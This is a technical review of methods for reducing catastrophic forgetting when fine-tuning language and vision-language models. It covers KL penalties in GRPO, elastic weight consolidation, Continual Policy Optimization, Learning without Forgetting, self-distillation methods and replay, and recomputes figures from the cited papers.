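GRPO often includes a reverse KL term from a reference model, computed on the current task's prompts. The term was originally meant to stop the model from over-optimising the reward. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo and colleagues argue that it makes the model learn less without reducing forgetting, because forgetting depends on drift on old prompts. They think it could help only if the new prompts closely resembled the old ones.

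They tested this on MRCL, a benchmark they built from image-reasoning datasets released between May and October 2025. They chose recent data to lower the risk that the models had seen it in pretraining. They trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, on the benchmark's five tasks in sequence: medical images, finding the shortest path through a grid, geometry, jigsaw-like puzzles and financial charts.

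Reinforcement learning caused forgetting on MRCL. The 4B model had a BWT of −13.6 after GRPO without the KL term, compared with −28.1 after SFT. This comparison of training methods is confounded because the SFT models answered directly while the others reasoned step by step.

The effect of the KL term is less clear than Luo and colleagues suggest. The final column of the table below shows BWT, calculated from the accuracies they report after each stage. They report no results with the KL term for the 8B model.

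| Model and method | Mean accuracy after each task's own stage | Mean accuracy at the end | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, no KL term | 55.90 | 44.29 | −14.5 |
| 2B, with KL term | 48.82 | 42.32 | −8.1 |
| 4B, no KL term | 59.34 | 48.46 | −13.6 |
| 4B, with KL term | 58.67 | 52.15 | −8.2 |
| 8B, no KL term | 66.06 | 56.56 | −11.9 |

The term reduced forgetting by about 40 per cent at both model sizes tested. On the 4B model, it reduced learning by less than a point, and final accuracy rose by 3.7 points. On the 2B model, learning fell by seven points, which outweighed the reduction in forgetting. The paper's claim that the term doesn't mitigate forgetting is therefore inconsistent with its own figures, but its weaker claim, that the term gives no consistent gain in final accuracy, is correct.

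Even this difference between the two sizes depends almost entirely on the grid-navigation task, where an answer counts only if every step of the path is right. Without that task, the 4B model ended at 57.0 with the term and 56.8 without it, and the 2B model at 51.8 and 51.1. On navigation, the 4B model ended 17 points higher with the term. The 2B model ended 13 points lower, and it had reached only 26 per cent in the navigation training stage, compared with 55 without the term. A model that learns less also has less to forget, which makes its BWT look better.

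These results are for a single penalty coefficient, 0.04, and a smaller one might have suited the 2B model better. Measuring drift on old prompts with and without the penalty would have tested the argument more directly. Luo and colleagues measured such drift for other methods, but not for this comparison.

They also describe Shenfeld and colleagues as crediting the KL term for part of reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without one. Their law concerns the drift that results from training, which can be small even without a penalty. Adding a penalty is a different intervention and can simply make the model learn less, as it did at 2B.

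### A penalty on important weights

The other substitute starts from drift on old prompts and approximates it by a function of the weights. Let θ̃ be the weights at the end of the old task and θ the current ones, and let K(θ) be the forward KL between their outputs, averaged over old prompts. For a small change Δ = θ − θ̃, K follows the quadratic approximation from the previous section:

K(θ) ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ

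The Fisher information matrix F is the curvature of K at θ̃. It equals the negative of the average second derivative of log π(y | x) under the old model. Because the probabilities of all answers always add up to one, this is the same as the average of ∇ log π · (∇ log π)ᵀ, so calculating F takes only first derivatives. The old prompts enter the formula only through F, so a trainer can calculate F when the old task ends, delete the data, and still estimate later drift.

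For a model with four billion weights, though, F would have 1.6 × 10¹⁹ entries. The usual remedy is to keep only the diagonal:

K(θ) ≈ ½ · Σₖ Fₖₖ · (θₖ − θ̃ₖ)²

Here Fₖₖ is the squared derivative of an answer's log-probability with respect to weight k, averaged over old prompts and answers sampled from the old model. It is large if a small change in that weight would noticeably change the outputs.

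This is the penalty in elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced well before the current generation of language models. EWC minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σₖ Fₖₖ · (θₖ − θ̃ₖ)²

where λ sets the importance of the old task. They reached this formula through Bayesian statistics instead of the KL divergence. After the old task, the plausible values of the weights form a probability distribution, which then serves as the prior for the new task. Approximating this distribution by a bell curve centred on θ̃, with a precision of Fₖₖ for each weight, gives the same quadratic penalty.

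In one EWC experiment, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. A penalty with the same strength on every weight protected the first task but left the network unable to learn the next one properly. EWC allowed it to learn both. Another experiment trained a single network on ten Atari games, with each game's score measured relative to human play and capped at 1. Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1 because the network stayed good at only about one game at a time. With EWC it learned several games, but it still scored lower than ten separate networks.

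### Errors in the diagonal approximation

Dropping the off-diagonal entries of F ignores how weights act together. Suppose a logit is the sum of two weights and both answers start at probability 0.5. Raising one weight by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 leaves the output unchanged, but the diagonal formula gives a drift of 0.0625 nats. Raising both by 0.5 causes a drift of about 0.12 nats, but the diagonal formula still gives 0.0625. The underestimate gets worse as more weights move together. If a logit is the sum of a thousand weights and all of them rise by the same small amount, the full quadratic formula gives a thousand times as much drift as the diagonal one.

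Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of such errors when they added random noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the values gave some indication of which weights mattered. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher estimate, did as much damage as the noise on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

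This may help to explain why the Fisher-weighted distance in the ParityMNIST table accounted for only 58 per cent of the variance in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher information on the old task's inputs, so the distance roughly estimates old-task drift, but it accounted for no more of the variance than the spectral norm of the weight change, which uses no old data. Another likely reason is that fine-tuning moved the weights too far for a second-order expansion to hold.

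How F is computed also matters, but *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) found that papers on EWC rarely describe it. The derivation uses answers sampled from the old model's own distribution. Many programs use the gold answers instead, which gives the "empirical Fisher". The two agree on average if the model's probabilities match the data, but they can differ greatly on individual prompts. For a prompt where the model gives the gold answer a probability of 0.99, the Fisher information of the logit is 0.0099, while the empirical version is 0.0001. Some popular libraries add a further error by summing the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so opposite gradients cancel.

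Van de Ven compared these variants on an image-classification benchmark with five tasks. Accuracy was 69.5 per cent without EWC and 84.9 per cent with EWC using the exact Fisher calculation. Sampling one answer per image from the model gave 83.8 per cent, the empirical Fisher 83.3 and the batch version 83.4. An exact calculation on only 500 images gave 84.6 per cent, so he recommends reducing computation by using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. The exact method is impractical for a language model because it would need a separate gradient for each of some 50,000 possible tokens at every position. Sampling from the old model is feasible and gives the correct value on average.

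### Continual Policy Optimization

Luo and colleagues avoided the Fisher calculation because its extra gradients and stored values are a burden when training runs across many processors. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), estimates each weight's importance to a task from how far the weight moved during that task.

When a task ends, CPO ranks the weights within each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) by how far they moved. It adds the top 2.5 per cent to a protected set, or the top 10 per cent for the 2B model, and weights never leave this set. During the next task, the loss includes the penalty

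(λ/m) · Σ |θₖ − θ̃ₖ|

where the sum runs over the m protected weights and θ̃ is the previous checkpoint. The trainer needs to keep only that checkpoint and a list of protected weights.

The argument for this proxy is that a policy gradient multiplies the derivative of the log-probability by a measure of how good the answer was. Fₖₖ is the average square of the same derivative, so weights with large Fisher values tend to receive large gradients and move further. Luo and colleagues prove that, under plain gradient descent, a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to Cₖ · Fₖₖ, where Cₖ depends mostly on how consistently that weight's gradients point the same way. If Cₖ is similar for all weights, ranking them by movement or by Fisher information gives the same order.

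However, Cₖ could vary a great deal between weights. Over N steps, it is about N for a weight whose gradients are pure noise and can approach N² for one whose gradients always agree. Most of the tasks received 600 steps, so two equally important weights could differ in squared movement by a factor of several hundred. An appendix relaxes the assumption, requiring only that enough of the important weights have a large Cₖ.

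A bigger problem is that the proof assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, which removes most of the differences in scale that the argument relies on. How far a weight moves should then mainly reflect how consistently its gradients pointed in the same direction. That consistency may also be a good sign that a task depends on the weight, but the proof gives a different reason.

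CPO worked well, at least on the two larger models. Luo and colleagues added it to GSPO, a variant of GRPO that adjusts its updates using the probability of whole answers instead of single tokens. The BWT figures again follow from their reported accuracies.

| Model and method | Mean accuracy after each task's own stage | Mean accuracy at the end | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GSPO | 64.70 | 49.89 | −18.5 |
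| 2B, CPO | 65.34 | 53.82 | −14.4 |
| 4B, GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | −17.7 |
| 4B, CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | −3.0 |
| 8B, GSPO | 69.36 | 55.56 | −17.3 |
| 8B, CPO | 69.23 | 67.48 | −2.2 |

CPO removed most of the forgetting at 4B and 8B, with almost no loss of learning. Its gain at 4B is also broader than the gain from GRPO's KL term. Without the navigation task, CPO's final average is 65.7 and GSPO's is 59.1. The 2B model still forgot heavily, even though CPO protected a larger share of its weights.

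Drift on old prompts, measured from each earlier task's final checkpoint, fits these results. On the 4B and 8B models, drift stayed low throughout with CPO and was substantially higher with GSPO, and the gap was wider in the later stages. CPO therefore limited cumulative drift on old prompts without using any of them in training.

### Absolute or squared changes

CPO's penalty differs from the one in the derivation, which is a weighted sum of squared changes (an L2 penalty). CPO uses unweighted absolute changes (an L1 penalty). An ablation on the 4B model shows that this makes a large difference:

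| Method | Mean accuracy at the end |
|---|---|
| GSPO, no penalty | 55.93 |
| L1 penalty on randomly chosen weights | 56.15 |
| L2 penalty on the weights that moved most | 57.36 |
| L1 penalty on the weights that moved most | 67.32 |

The choice of weights matters, since protecting a random set of the same size achieved almost nothing. But even with the right weights, the squared penalty gained only 1.4 points, while the absolute penalty gained 11.4. The Fisher approximation alone therefore doesn't explain why CPO works.

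Luo and colleagues point out that a squared (L2) penalty pulls less on a weight the closer it is to its old value, so many protected weights can each move a little. An absolute (L1) penalty pulls equally hard at any distance, so a weight stays in place unless the gradient from the new task is stronger. They found that most protected weights hardly moved under L1, while under L2 the movement was spread across many of them.

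Small movements in many weights are also the situation in which the diagonal formula can badly underestimate drift. The off-diagonal entries of F provide a theoretical reason to prefer absolute changes, because for any change in the weights,

Δᵀ F Δ ≤ ( Σₖ √Fₖₖ · |Δₖ| )²

The two sides are equal when all the effects add up, as in the thousand-weight example. Luo and colleagues use this inequality to prove a bound on forgetting that contains their L1 penalty. The bound is very loose, though, because the right-hand side can exceed the left by a factor as large as the number of weights if the effects of different weights are unrelated. CPO protects roughly a hundred million weights in the 4B model after the first task.

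The ablation may also exaggerate the advantage of L1. Luo and colleagues used a coefficient of 100 for L1 and 100,000 for L2, and report no search over other values. If the two penalties are otherwise scaled alike, they pull equally hard on a weight that has moved by 0.0005. At their learning rate of 0.000005, a weight that took 600 steps in random directions would move only about 0.0001, and at that distance the L2 pull is five times weaker than the L1 pull. They show that the L2 penalty was active during training, but not that it was as strong as the L1 penalty. A larger L2 coefficient might have closed part of the gap.

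CPO also preserved skills the model had before the sequence. Its derivation doesn't cover these skills, because the protected set is empty during the first task and afterwards contains only weights that moved in training. On eleven outside benchmarks, the 4B model averaged 59.5 before training, 50.9 after GSPO and 64.3 after CPO. Some scores still fell after CPO. Accuracy on questions about everyday photographs dropped from 68.2 to 49.4, lower than after GSPO, while accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, rose from 56.9 to 73.9. Luo and colleagues suggest that the gains come from useful skills that build up across tasks when later training doesn't erase them.

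## Teacher networks as anchors

CPO limits drift indirectly, by holding selected weights in place. With a teacher network, a trainer can work on the outputs themselves.

Whether a teacher prevents forgetting depends on which model it is and which prompts it runs on. An earlier checkpoint directly limits the drift in the square-root bound only if it runs on old prompts. Several recent methods instead use the current model as the teacher, with extra information in its prompt. These methods aim to teach the new task with smaller changes than SFT would make.

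### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, developed a method (LwF) for image classifiers whose original training data are no longer available. Suppose a network sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large image collection, and a developer wants it to recognise bird species too. Before training, the developer runs the network on the new bird photographs and records the probability it gives to each ImageNet category. The developer then adds a set of outputs for the bird species and minimises

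L = L_new + λ · L_old

L_new is the ordinary cross-entropy on the bird labels. L_old is the cross-entropy between the original network's recorded probabilities for the old categories and the current network's probabilities on the same photographs. It equals the forward KL from the original network plus a constant. The original network is therefore the teacher, and its inputs come from the new task. Li and Hoiem softened both sets of probabilities by taking square roots and rescaling, which gives unlikely categories more weight, but other measures of closeness worked almost as well.

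The tests of the method used AlexNet, a small network by current standards, which classified about 57 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. The table shows how many points this accuracy fell with each way of learning a new task.

| New task | Plain fine-tuning | LwF | Joint training with ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Indoor scenes | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
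| Bird species | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

LwF prevented more than half of the forgetting for objects, scenes and birds, but only about a quarter for digits. Joint training on digits and photographs caused almost no forgetting, so the network had enough capacity for both tasks. LwF probably did poorly on digits because of the choice of inputs, since fixing a network's outputs on images of digits leaves its outputs on photographs largely free to change. Forgetting can also be serious when the tasks are more closely related. With VGG, a larger network, learning the bird species lowered performance on the old task by 8.2 points under LwF, compared with 18.1 under plain fine-tuning and 0.2 under joint training.

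Li and Hoiem also report that other researchers developed a nearly identical method but concluded the opposite, that retaining old data is necessary. Those researchers had paired small old datasets with large new ones, while Li and Hoiem did the reverse. In a longer sequence of tasks, Li and Hoiem recorded new outputs before each new task, so the anchor changed each time. After several tasks, accuracy on the original task fell below that of joint training.

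Joint training also has an advantage that no teacher of this kind can provide. In *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) saved a copy of an image network after each stage of training and combined the features of all the copies, which rules out forgetting. The combination still did worse than a network trained jointly on all the data so far. Some useful features apparently emerge only when a network trains on old and new examples together, and an old checkpoint can preserve only the features it already has. Replaying old examples seems to restore some of the benefit of joint training.

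LwF also relies on the classifier having separate outputs for ImageNet and for the birds, so a network can in principle keep its old outputs exactly and still learn the birds. A language model has only one distribution over the next token. On a new task's prompts, training is usually supposed to change the old model's answer, so matching that answer works against learning. This may be why GRPO's KL term made the 2B model in *RL Forgets!* learn less. For language models, an earlier checkpoint makes more sense as a teacher on prompts from outside the new task.

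### Distillation from an earlier checkpoint

*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by Kevin Lu and researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines, describes training an assistant to answer questions about the company's internal documents while still following instructions well. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, on the documents taught it their contents but damaged its instruction following. The researchers then repaired the damage by training on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

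Each step of the repair works as follows:

1. The student samples answers to prompts from Tulu 3, a broad collection of chat and instruction-following prompts.
2. The teacher computes the probability of each token in these answers, given the prompt and the tokens before it.
3. Each token receives a reward of log π_teacher − log π_student.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with a high reward more probable.

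The average reward at each position is minus the reverse KL between the two models' next-token distributions, so the updates move the student towards the teacher. The updates leave out each token's effect on later tokens, and the researchers found no benefit from including it.

| Model | Questions on internal documents | Instruction following (IF-eval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
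| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from Qwen3-8B | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points of instruction following that the model had lost in the mixed training. It also raised the score on the documents from 36 to 41 per cent, although the teacher had never trained on them. Thinking Machines describe this as positive transfer. They also found that training on raw documents made the model worse at answering questions, so the distillation may have helped the student use knowledge it already had.

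Before the repair, the model had retained most of its instruction following, because 30 per cent of its training data were chat answers from Qwen3-8B. A model that had fallen to 45 per cent might be harder to repair, because the student receives a signal only on text it generates itself, and a reverse KL objective does little to restore an answer that has become very rare.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tried the same repair on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT on each of three tasks. Before training, the model averaged 65.5 on six general benchmarks. SFT on chemistry questions lowered this to 53.4, and distillation from the original model raised it to 60.2. The average was 56.0 after SFT on tool use and 63.7 after distillation; for medical questions, it was 60.2 and then 62.6. Distillation recovered 45 to 81 per cent of the lost points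 and changed scores on the new tasks by at most 0.2 points.

*Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) describes a related design for a commercial shopping search model. The developers could not replay the base model's training data because its makers had not released it, so they used the base model as a teacher on general prompts while continuing to train on shopping data. The shopping data gives the new skill some protection during the repair, whereas Thinking Machines' second stage contains no document data.

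*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes a design that comes closer to what the square-root bound requires. Its developers trained for several objectives in sequence and found that earlier skills deteriorated. In a final stage, they used the last checkpoints of the preceding stages as teachers and took prompts from those stages' training sets. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage". The reward for each token is the same log-ratio that Thinking Machines used. For skills that have their own checkpoint, this reward compares the student with the right anchor on real old prompts.

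*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) chooses its teachers differently, taking the checkpoint with the best validation score in each benchmark category from anywhere in the pipeline. That makes sense if the aim is a good final model. But the best checkpoint for a skill may come from well after the stage that taught it, so comparing the model with that checkpoint does not measure drift since that stage.

On-policy distillation does not prevent forgetting if it uses only new prompts. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model learned logic, mathematics and code in turn from specialist teachers. Its score on GYM, a reasoning benchmark, fell from 43.24 to 30.55 during the code stage. Adding old prompts, with the previous version of the student as their teacher, raised the average score across benchmarks. However, the forgetting was concentrated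 in a few places, and some of it reflected changes in answer format. The scoring program for the MuSR test, for example, reads only a line that names the chosen option in a particular way.

### Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning

In these designs the teacher restores old skills after training has damaged them. Shenfeld and colleagues instead use a teacher to train the model on the new task, hoping to do less damage. Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), relies on the fact that a language model can often do a task better when its prompt includes an example.

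For a new-task prompt x with a demonstration c, such as an expert's answer, the student's input is x alone. The teacher is a copy of the same model, and its input contains both x and c, followed by a request to answer in its own way. The student samples an answer, both models compute next-token probabilities along it, and training reduces

L(θ) = KL( π_θ(· | x) || π_teacher(· | x, c) )

SDFT's loss consists only of this divergence, with no cross-entropy term on the demonstration and no separate penalty for drifting from an earlier checkpoint. SDFT also uses no old prompts.

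The formula is a reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results with the forward KL at each token position. This differs from the forward KL over whole answers because the student still generates the text.

They justify the loss by treating it as reinforcement learning with a hidden reward. Suppose a training step maximises the expected reward r minus β times the reverse KL from the current model π_k. The best new model is then

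π*(y | x) ∝ π_k(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

If the teacher is a good approximation to π*, the implied reward is, up to scale and an additive constant,

log π_teacher(y | x, c) − log π_k(y | x)

and maximising it gives the same gradient as the loss. The algebra alone doesn't show that the teacher is a good one, because every distribution is optimal for some reward. The argument needs a teacher that succeeds at the task and stays close to the current model.

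Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions on ToolAlpaca, a dataset that requires the model to choose the right call to a software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 per cent of the examples unaided and all of them with a demonstration. They read 50 of the teacher's answers and found the reasoning valid in each. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations with SFT. A student trained with SDFT can end up further than 0.68 nats from the original model, because by default the teacher's weights follow the student's during training.

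Models trained with SDFT learned more than those trained with SFT in all three main experiments, and they kept more of their general skills. The general score in the table is the average over the same six benchmarks. The original model's average was 65.5.

| New task | New-task score, SFT | New-task score, SDFT | General score, SFT | General score, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
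| Tool use | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

After SDFT on chemistry, instruction following fell from 74.3 to 66.8, but the average obscures part of this drop because Python programming improved. SFT lowered instruction following much further, to 35.3. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained models on the three tasks in sequence. With SFT, the model lost each skill soon after the next stage began, while with SDFT it largely kept them.

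They also tested whether SDFT can teach new facts, using Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The teacher's prompt contained the article and a worked answer. The model trained with SDFT answered 89 per cent of questions correctly in every detail, compared with 80 per cent for SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, the scores were 98 and 80 per cent. When the teacher's prompt contained only the article, SDFT produced answers correct in every detail for only 75 per cent of questions, so much of the benefit depended on the worked answers.

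SDFT works poorly if the model is bad at learning from its prompt. On the chemistry questions, a 3B model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while a 7B model scored four points higher with SDFT and a 14B model seven points higher. SDFT also takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times the running time of SFT, because it generates answers during training.

The student sometimes copies phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", when its prompt contains no such text. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss mostly removed these phrases. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty using SDFT for large changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it had not done so before. This makes sense, because a teacher that stays close to the current model cannot demonstrate very different behaviour.

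SDFT protects old skills indirectly. It relies on the link that *RL's Razor* found between drift on new prompts and forgetting, and that link varies from one pair of tasks to another.

### Self-distillation over four tasks

*Denser ≠ Better* tested how well this kind of training preserves skills over a longer sequence. It studied self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a relative of SDFT in which the teacher's prompt contains a correct solution, such as one from the model's own earlier attempts. The student again generates the answers, and it learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities by minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each distribution's KL divergence from a mixture of the two.

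The experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. The table compares SDPO with a frozen teacher to GRPO without a KL term, using scores on competition mathematics and tool use.

| Most recent stage | Maths, GRPO | Maths, SDPO | Tool use, GRPO | Tool use, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.71 | 32.71 | 48.90 | 48.90 |
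| Mathematics | 44.67 | 56.42 | 50.48 | 52.06 |
| Science | 54.88 | 49.29 | 52.06 | 48.49 |
| Tool use | 56.21 | 41.13 | 58.71 | 37.35 |
| Coding | 57.29 | 34.38 | 57.72 | 9.93 |

SDPO learned mathematics faster but lost nearly all of the gain by the end. GRPO's mathematics score kept rising after the mathematics stage ended. SDPO had a different problem with tool use, where its score fell during the stage meant to improve it. SDPO had raised the score to 55.51 when it trained on tool use alone, so the earlier stages probably left the model less able to learn.

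The model collapsed when the teacher moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student at every step. After the tool-use stage, it scored close to zero on every benchmark and endlessly repeated the formatting command that marks a final answer in the mathematics and science data, although tool-use prompts require a different format. *Denser ≠ Better* attributes the collapse to a feedback loop, in which the student produces the command, the teacher becomes more likely to produce it as its weights move towards the student's, and the next update strengthens the tendency further. Putting coding third instead avoided the complete collapse, but the tool-use score still fell below 1 per cent.

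SDPO used larger batches than GRPO and a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times GRPO's. This is an important confound, because part of SDPO's extra forgetting may come from larger updates rather than from the teacher. The learning rates followed earlier work on SDPO, and a lower rate suits GRPO's noisy reward.

Another experiment in the paper gives some idea of how large this part is. It took the model after SDPO training on mathematics and moved its weights most of the way back, keeping only 30 per cent of the change:

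| Model | Competition maths | Graduate science questions (GPQA) | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.71 | 62.94 | 81.62 |
| GRPO | 44.67 | 62.83 | 80.82 |
| SDPO, full change | 56.42 | 58.72 | 74.50 |
| SDPO, 30% of the change | 48.34 | 63.38 | 79.20 |

The reduced SDPO model was better than the GRPO model at mathematics, about as good on the science questions, and slightly worse at logic. So for a single task, much of SDPO's additional forgetting disappears when the two methods learn similar amounts. It is unclear whether this holds over four tasks. The frozen teacher also did much less damage on another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, whose overall average fell from 46.03 to 45.62. GRPO raised that average to 59.88.

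*Denser ≠ Better* also gives a theoretical reason why SDPO would drift more than necessary. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. If training must raise the success rate to 0.9, the smallest change, measured by the reverse KL from the original model, keeps the correct answers in their old ratio of four to one. Their probabilities become 0.72 and 0.18, and the divergence is 0.37 nats.

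Now suppose the teacher's prompt contains the less common correct answer as an example, so the teacher gives the two answers probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8. The success rate is still 0.9, but the divergence is 1.36 nats. The additional 1.00 nat is exactly the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the minimal one. The paper proves that this relation holds in general:

KL(teacher || original) = KL(minimal || original) + KL(teacher || minimal)

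The demonstration favours one correct answer over another, as the labels do in the ParityMNIST example. The theorem applies equally to SDFT. But the theorem compares the teacher with an ideal solution that GRPO may not reach, and it concerns drift on new prompts.

SDFT's results are compatible with this theory, because a teacher can be further from the original model than necessary and still be closer to it than a model after SFT. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, accordingly ranks SFT as the most forgetful, followed by dense self-distillation and then reinforcement learning with a reward for the whole answer. *Denser ≠ Better* provides weak evidence that SFT forgets the most. On an instruction-tuned version of the 4B model, the average score after three tasks was 0 for SFT, 11.63 for SDPO and 71.84 for GRPO. The evidence is weak because SFT had already reduced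 the competition mathematics score from 50.00 to 0.42 during the mathematics stage, which suggests that its data or settings were badly suited to the model.

### Frozen, averaged and refreshed teachers

A self-distillation teacher can keep its initial weights or follow the student. The usual way to follow is an exponential moving average,

teacher ← (1 − α) · teacher + α · student

after every step. With α = 5%, the initial weights make up only 8 per cent of the teacher after 50 steps. With α = 1%, they still make up 61 per cent.

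Evidence is mixed on whether the teacher should be frozen or updated with the student. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training with a frozen teacher was stable, but the student learned less because the teacher didn't benefit from what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher made training diverge, and a moving average worked best. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found instead that, for a 7B reasoning model, even a 5 per cent moving average shortened answers and reduced performance more than a frozen teacher did. The paper's explanation is that training makes the student more confident, which makes the teacher more confident, and the effect builds up.

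Answer length may explain some of the disagreement. SDFT capped answers at 2,048 tokens or fewer, while the SDPO experiments allowed 14,336, which gives the student many more chances to learn the teacher's small errors. The best setting also varied by task in the SDPO experiments, where the highest average came from α = 1% for mathematics, α = 2% for science and a frozen teacher for tool use.

A compromise is to update the teacher only occasionally and freeze it in between. *Denser ≠ Better* tested updates every ten steps in training on mathematics alone. Moving the teacher 40 per cent of the way to the student at each update shifts it about as far as moving it 5 per cent of the way at every step for ten steps.

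| Teacher | Competition maths | Logic puzzles | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.71 | 81.62 | 67.43 |
| Frozen | 56.42 | 74.50 | 71.88 |
| Replaced by the student every 10 steps | 57.50 | 74.68 | 72.94 |
| Averaged, 5% per step | 34.38 | 73.68 | 65.34 |
| Moved 40% every 10 steps | 55.00 | 73.50 | 71.84 |

At the same overall rate of movement, the average was 65.34 when the teacher moved in small steps and 71.84 when it moved in large ones. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) also found that completely freezing the teacher between updates makes this kind of training stable. A fixed target gives the student time to settle, and the student's random errors don't immediately become part of the teacher.

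These results are weak evidence about forgetting, however, because about four fifths of the 6.5-point gain comes from the two mathematics benchmarks in the average, which measure the skill being trained. Performance on logic puzzles fell by seven to eight points whichever teacher was used.

Periodic refreshing also doesn't limit cumulative drift, so a teacher that is stable from step to step can still lead the student far from its starting point. Suppose a demonstration always raises one of the teacher's logits by 1, and the student quickly learns to match it. With a frozen teacher, the student's logit rises by 1 and stops. With 5 per cent averaging, the teacher's logit keeps rising, and the student's is about 3.5 higher after 50 steps. If the student replaces the teacher every ten steps, the student's logit is 5 higher after the same 50 steps. In practice, the effect of a demonstration should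 fade once the student has learned its content, but an effect on style or confidence may persist.

### Which teachers limit drift on old prompts

The designs differ most in the prompts they use:

| Design | Teacher | Prompts | What the student matches | Direct limit on old-prompt drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | Network before the new task | New task's inputs | Recorded probabilities of the old categories | Only if new inputs resemble old ones |
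| Thinking Machines' repair | Original model | General chat prompts | Next-token probabilities on the student's answers | For skills that the chat prompts exercise |
| GLM-5's final stage | Checkpoints from earlier stages | Those stages' training prompts | The same | Yes |
| SDFT and SDPO | Current or initial model, with a demonstration or solution | New task's prompts | The same | No |

Even GLM-5's design only reduces drift that has already occurred, and further training on a new task would cause more. Thinking Machines therefore suggests alternating between fine-tuning and distillation. The original checkpoint can remain the teacher throughout, but it cannot restore skills that the model learned after it was saved.

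Learning a new task with SDFT causes less forgetting than with SFT, but SDFT does not limit how much the model can forget. An earlier checkpoint could be added as a second teacher on old prompts. The demonstration would then guide learning on the new task, while the checkpoint would help preserve the old answers.

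## KL penalties and drift budgets on old prompts

The simplest way to use an earlier checkpoint as a second teacher is to add one term to the ordinary training loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · average of KL( π_anchor || π_θ )

The loss adds a penalty, weighted by λ, to L_new, the cross-entropy on the new task. The penalty is the mean token KL from the square-root bound, measured against an anchor that is usually the previous checkpoint. The trainer estimates it by averaging over the token positions of stored answers to whichever old prompts are available. The coefficient λ sets how much drift training allows in exchange for a lower loss on the new task.

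### One training step

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) use almost exactly this loss in *InstructReplay*. They fine-tuned three chat models of three to four billion parameters on short questions and answers about new facts, taken from engineering documents or biomedical articles. They didn't have the models' original training prompts, so they used 9,600 general instructions covering mathematics, code, translation, academic questions and instruction following. Before training, they had each model answer every instruction once, in at most 512 tokens, and saved the answers.

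Each training step then works as follows:

1. The trainer draws 32 new-task examples and 32 saved answers.
2. The model in training runs on both sets, which gives the cross-entropy on the new answers and the model's current probabilities along the saved ones.
3. The frozen initial model runs on the saved answers and outputs its own probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
4. The trainer averages the forward KL over these positions, multiplies it by λ = 0.25 and adds it to the loss.
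5. The optimiser updates the model in training and leaves the frozen one alone.

At the first step the two models are identical, so the penalty starts to pull only once the new task has moved the outputs.

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, count a backward pass as equal to a forward pass, so the extra forward pass through the anchor model increases the compute per step by half. Their penalty is computed on the new task's inputs. If it used separate old prompts instead, the model in training would have to process those too, and a step would take about 2.5 times as much compute as plain SFT, assuming all sequences have the same length. The runs still used little compute in absolute terms, with InstructReplay needing at most 2.22 GPU-hours per model on the biomedical data.

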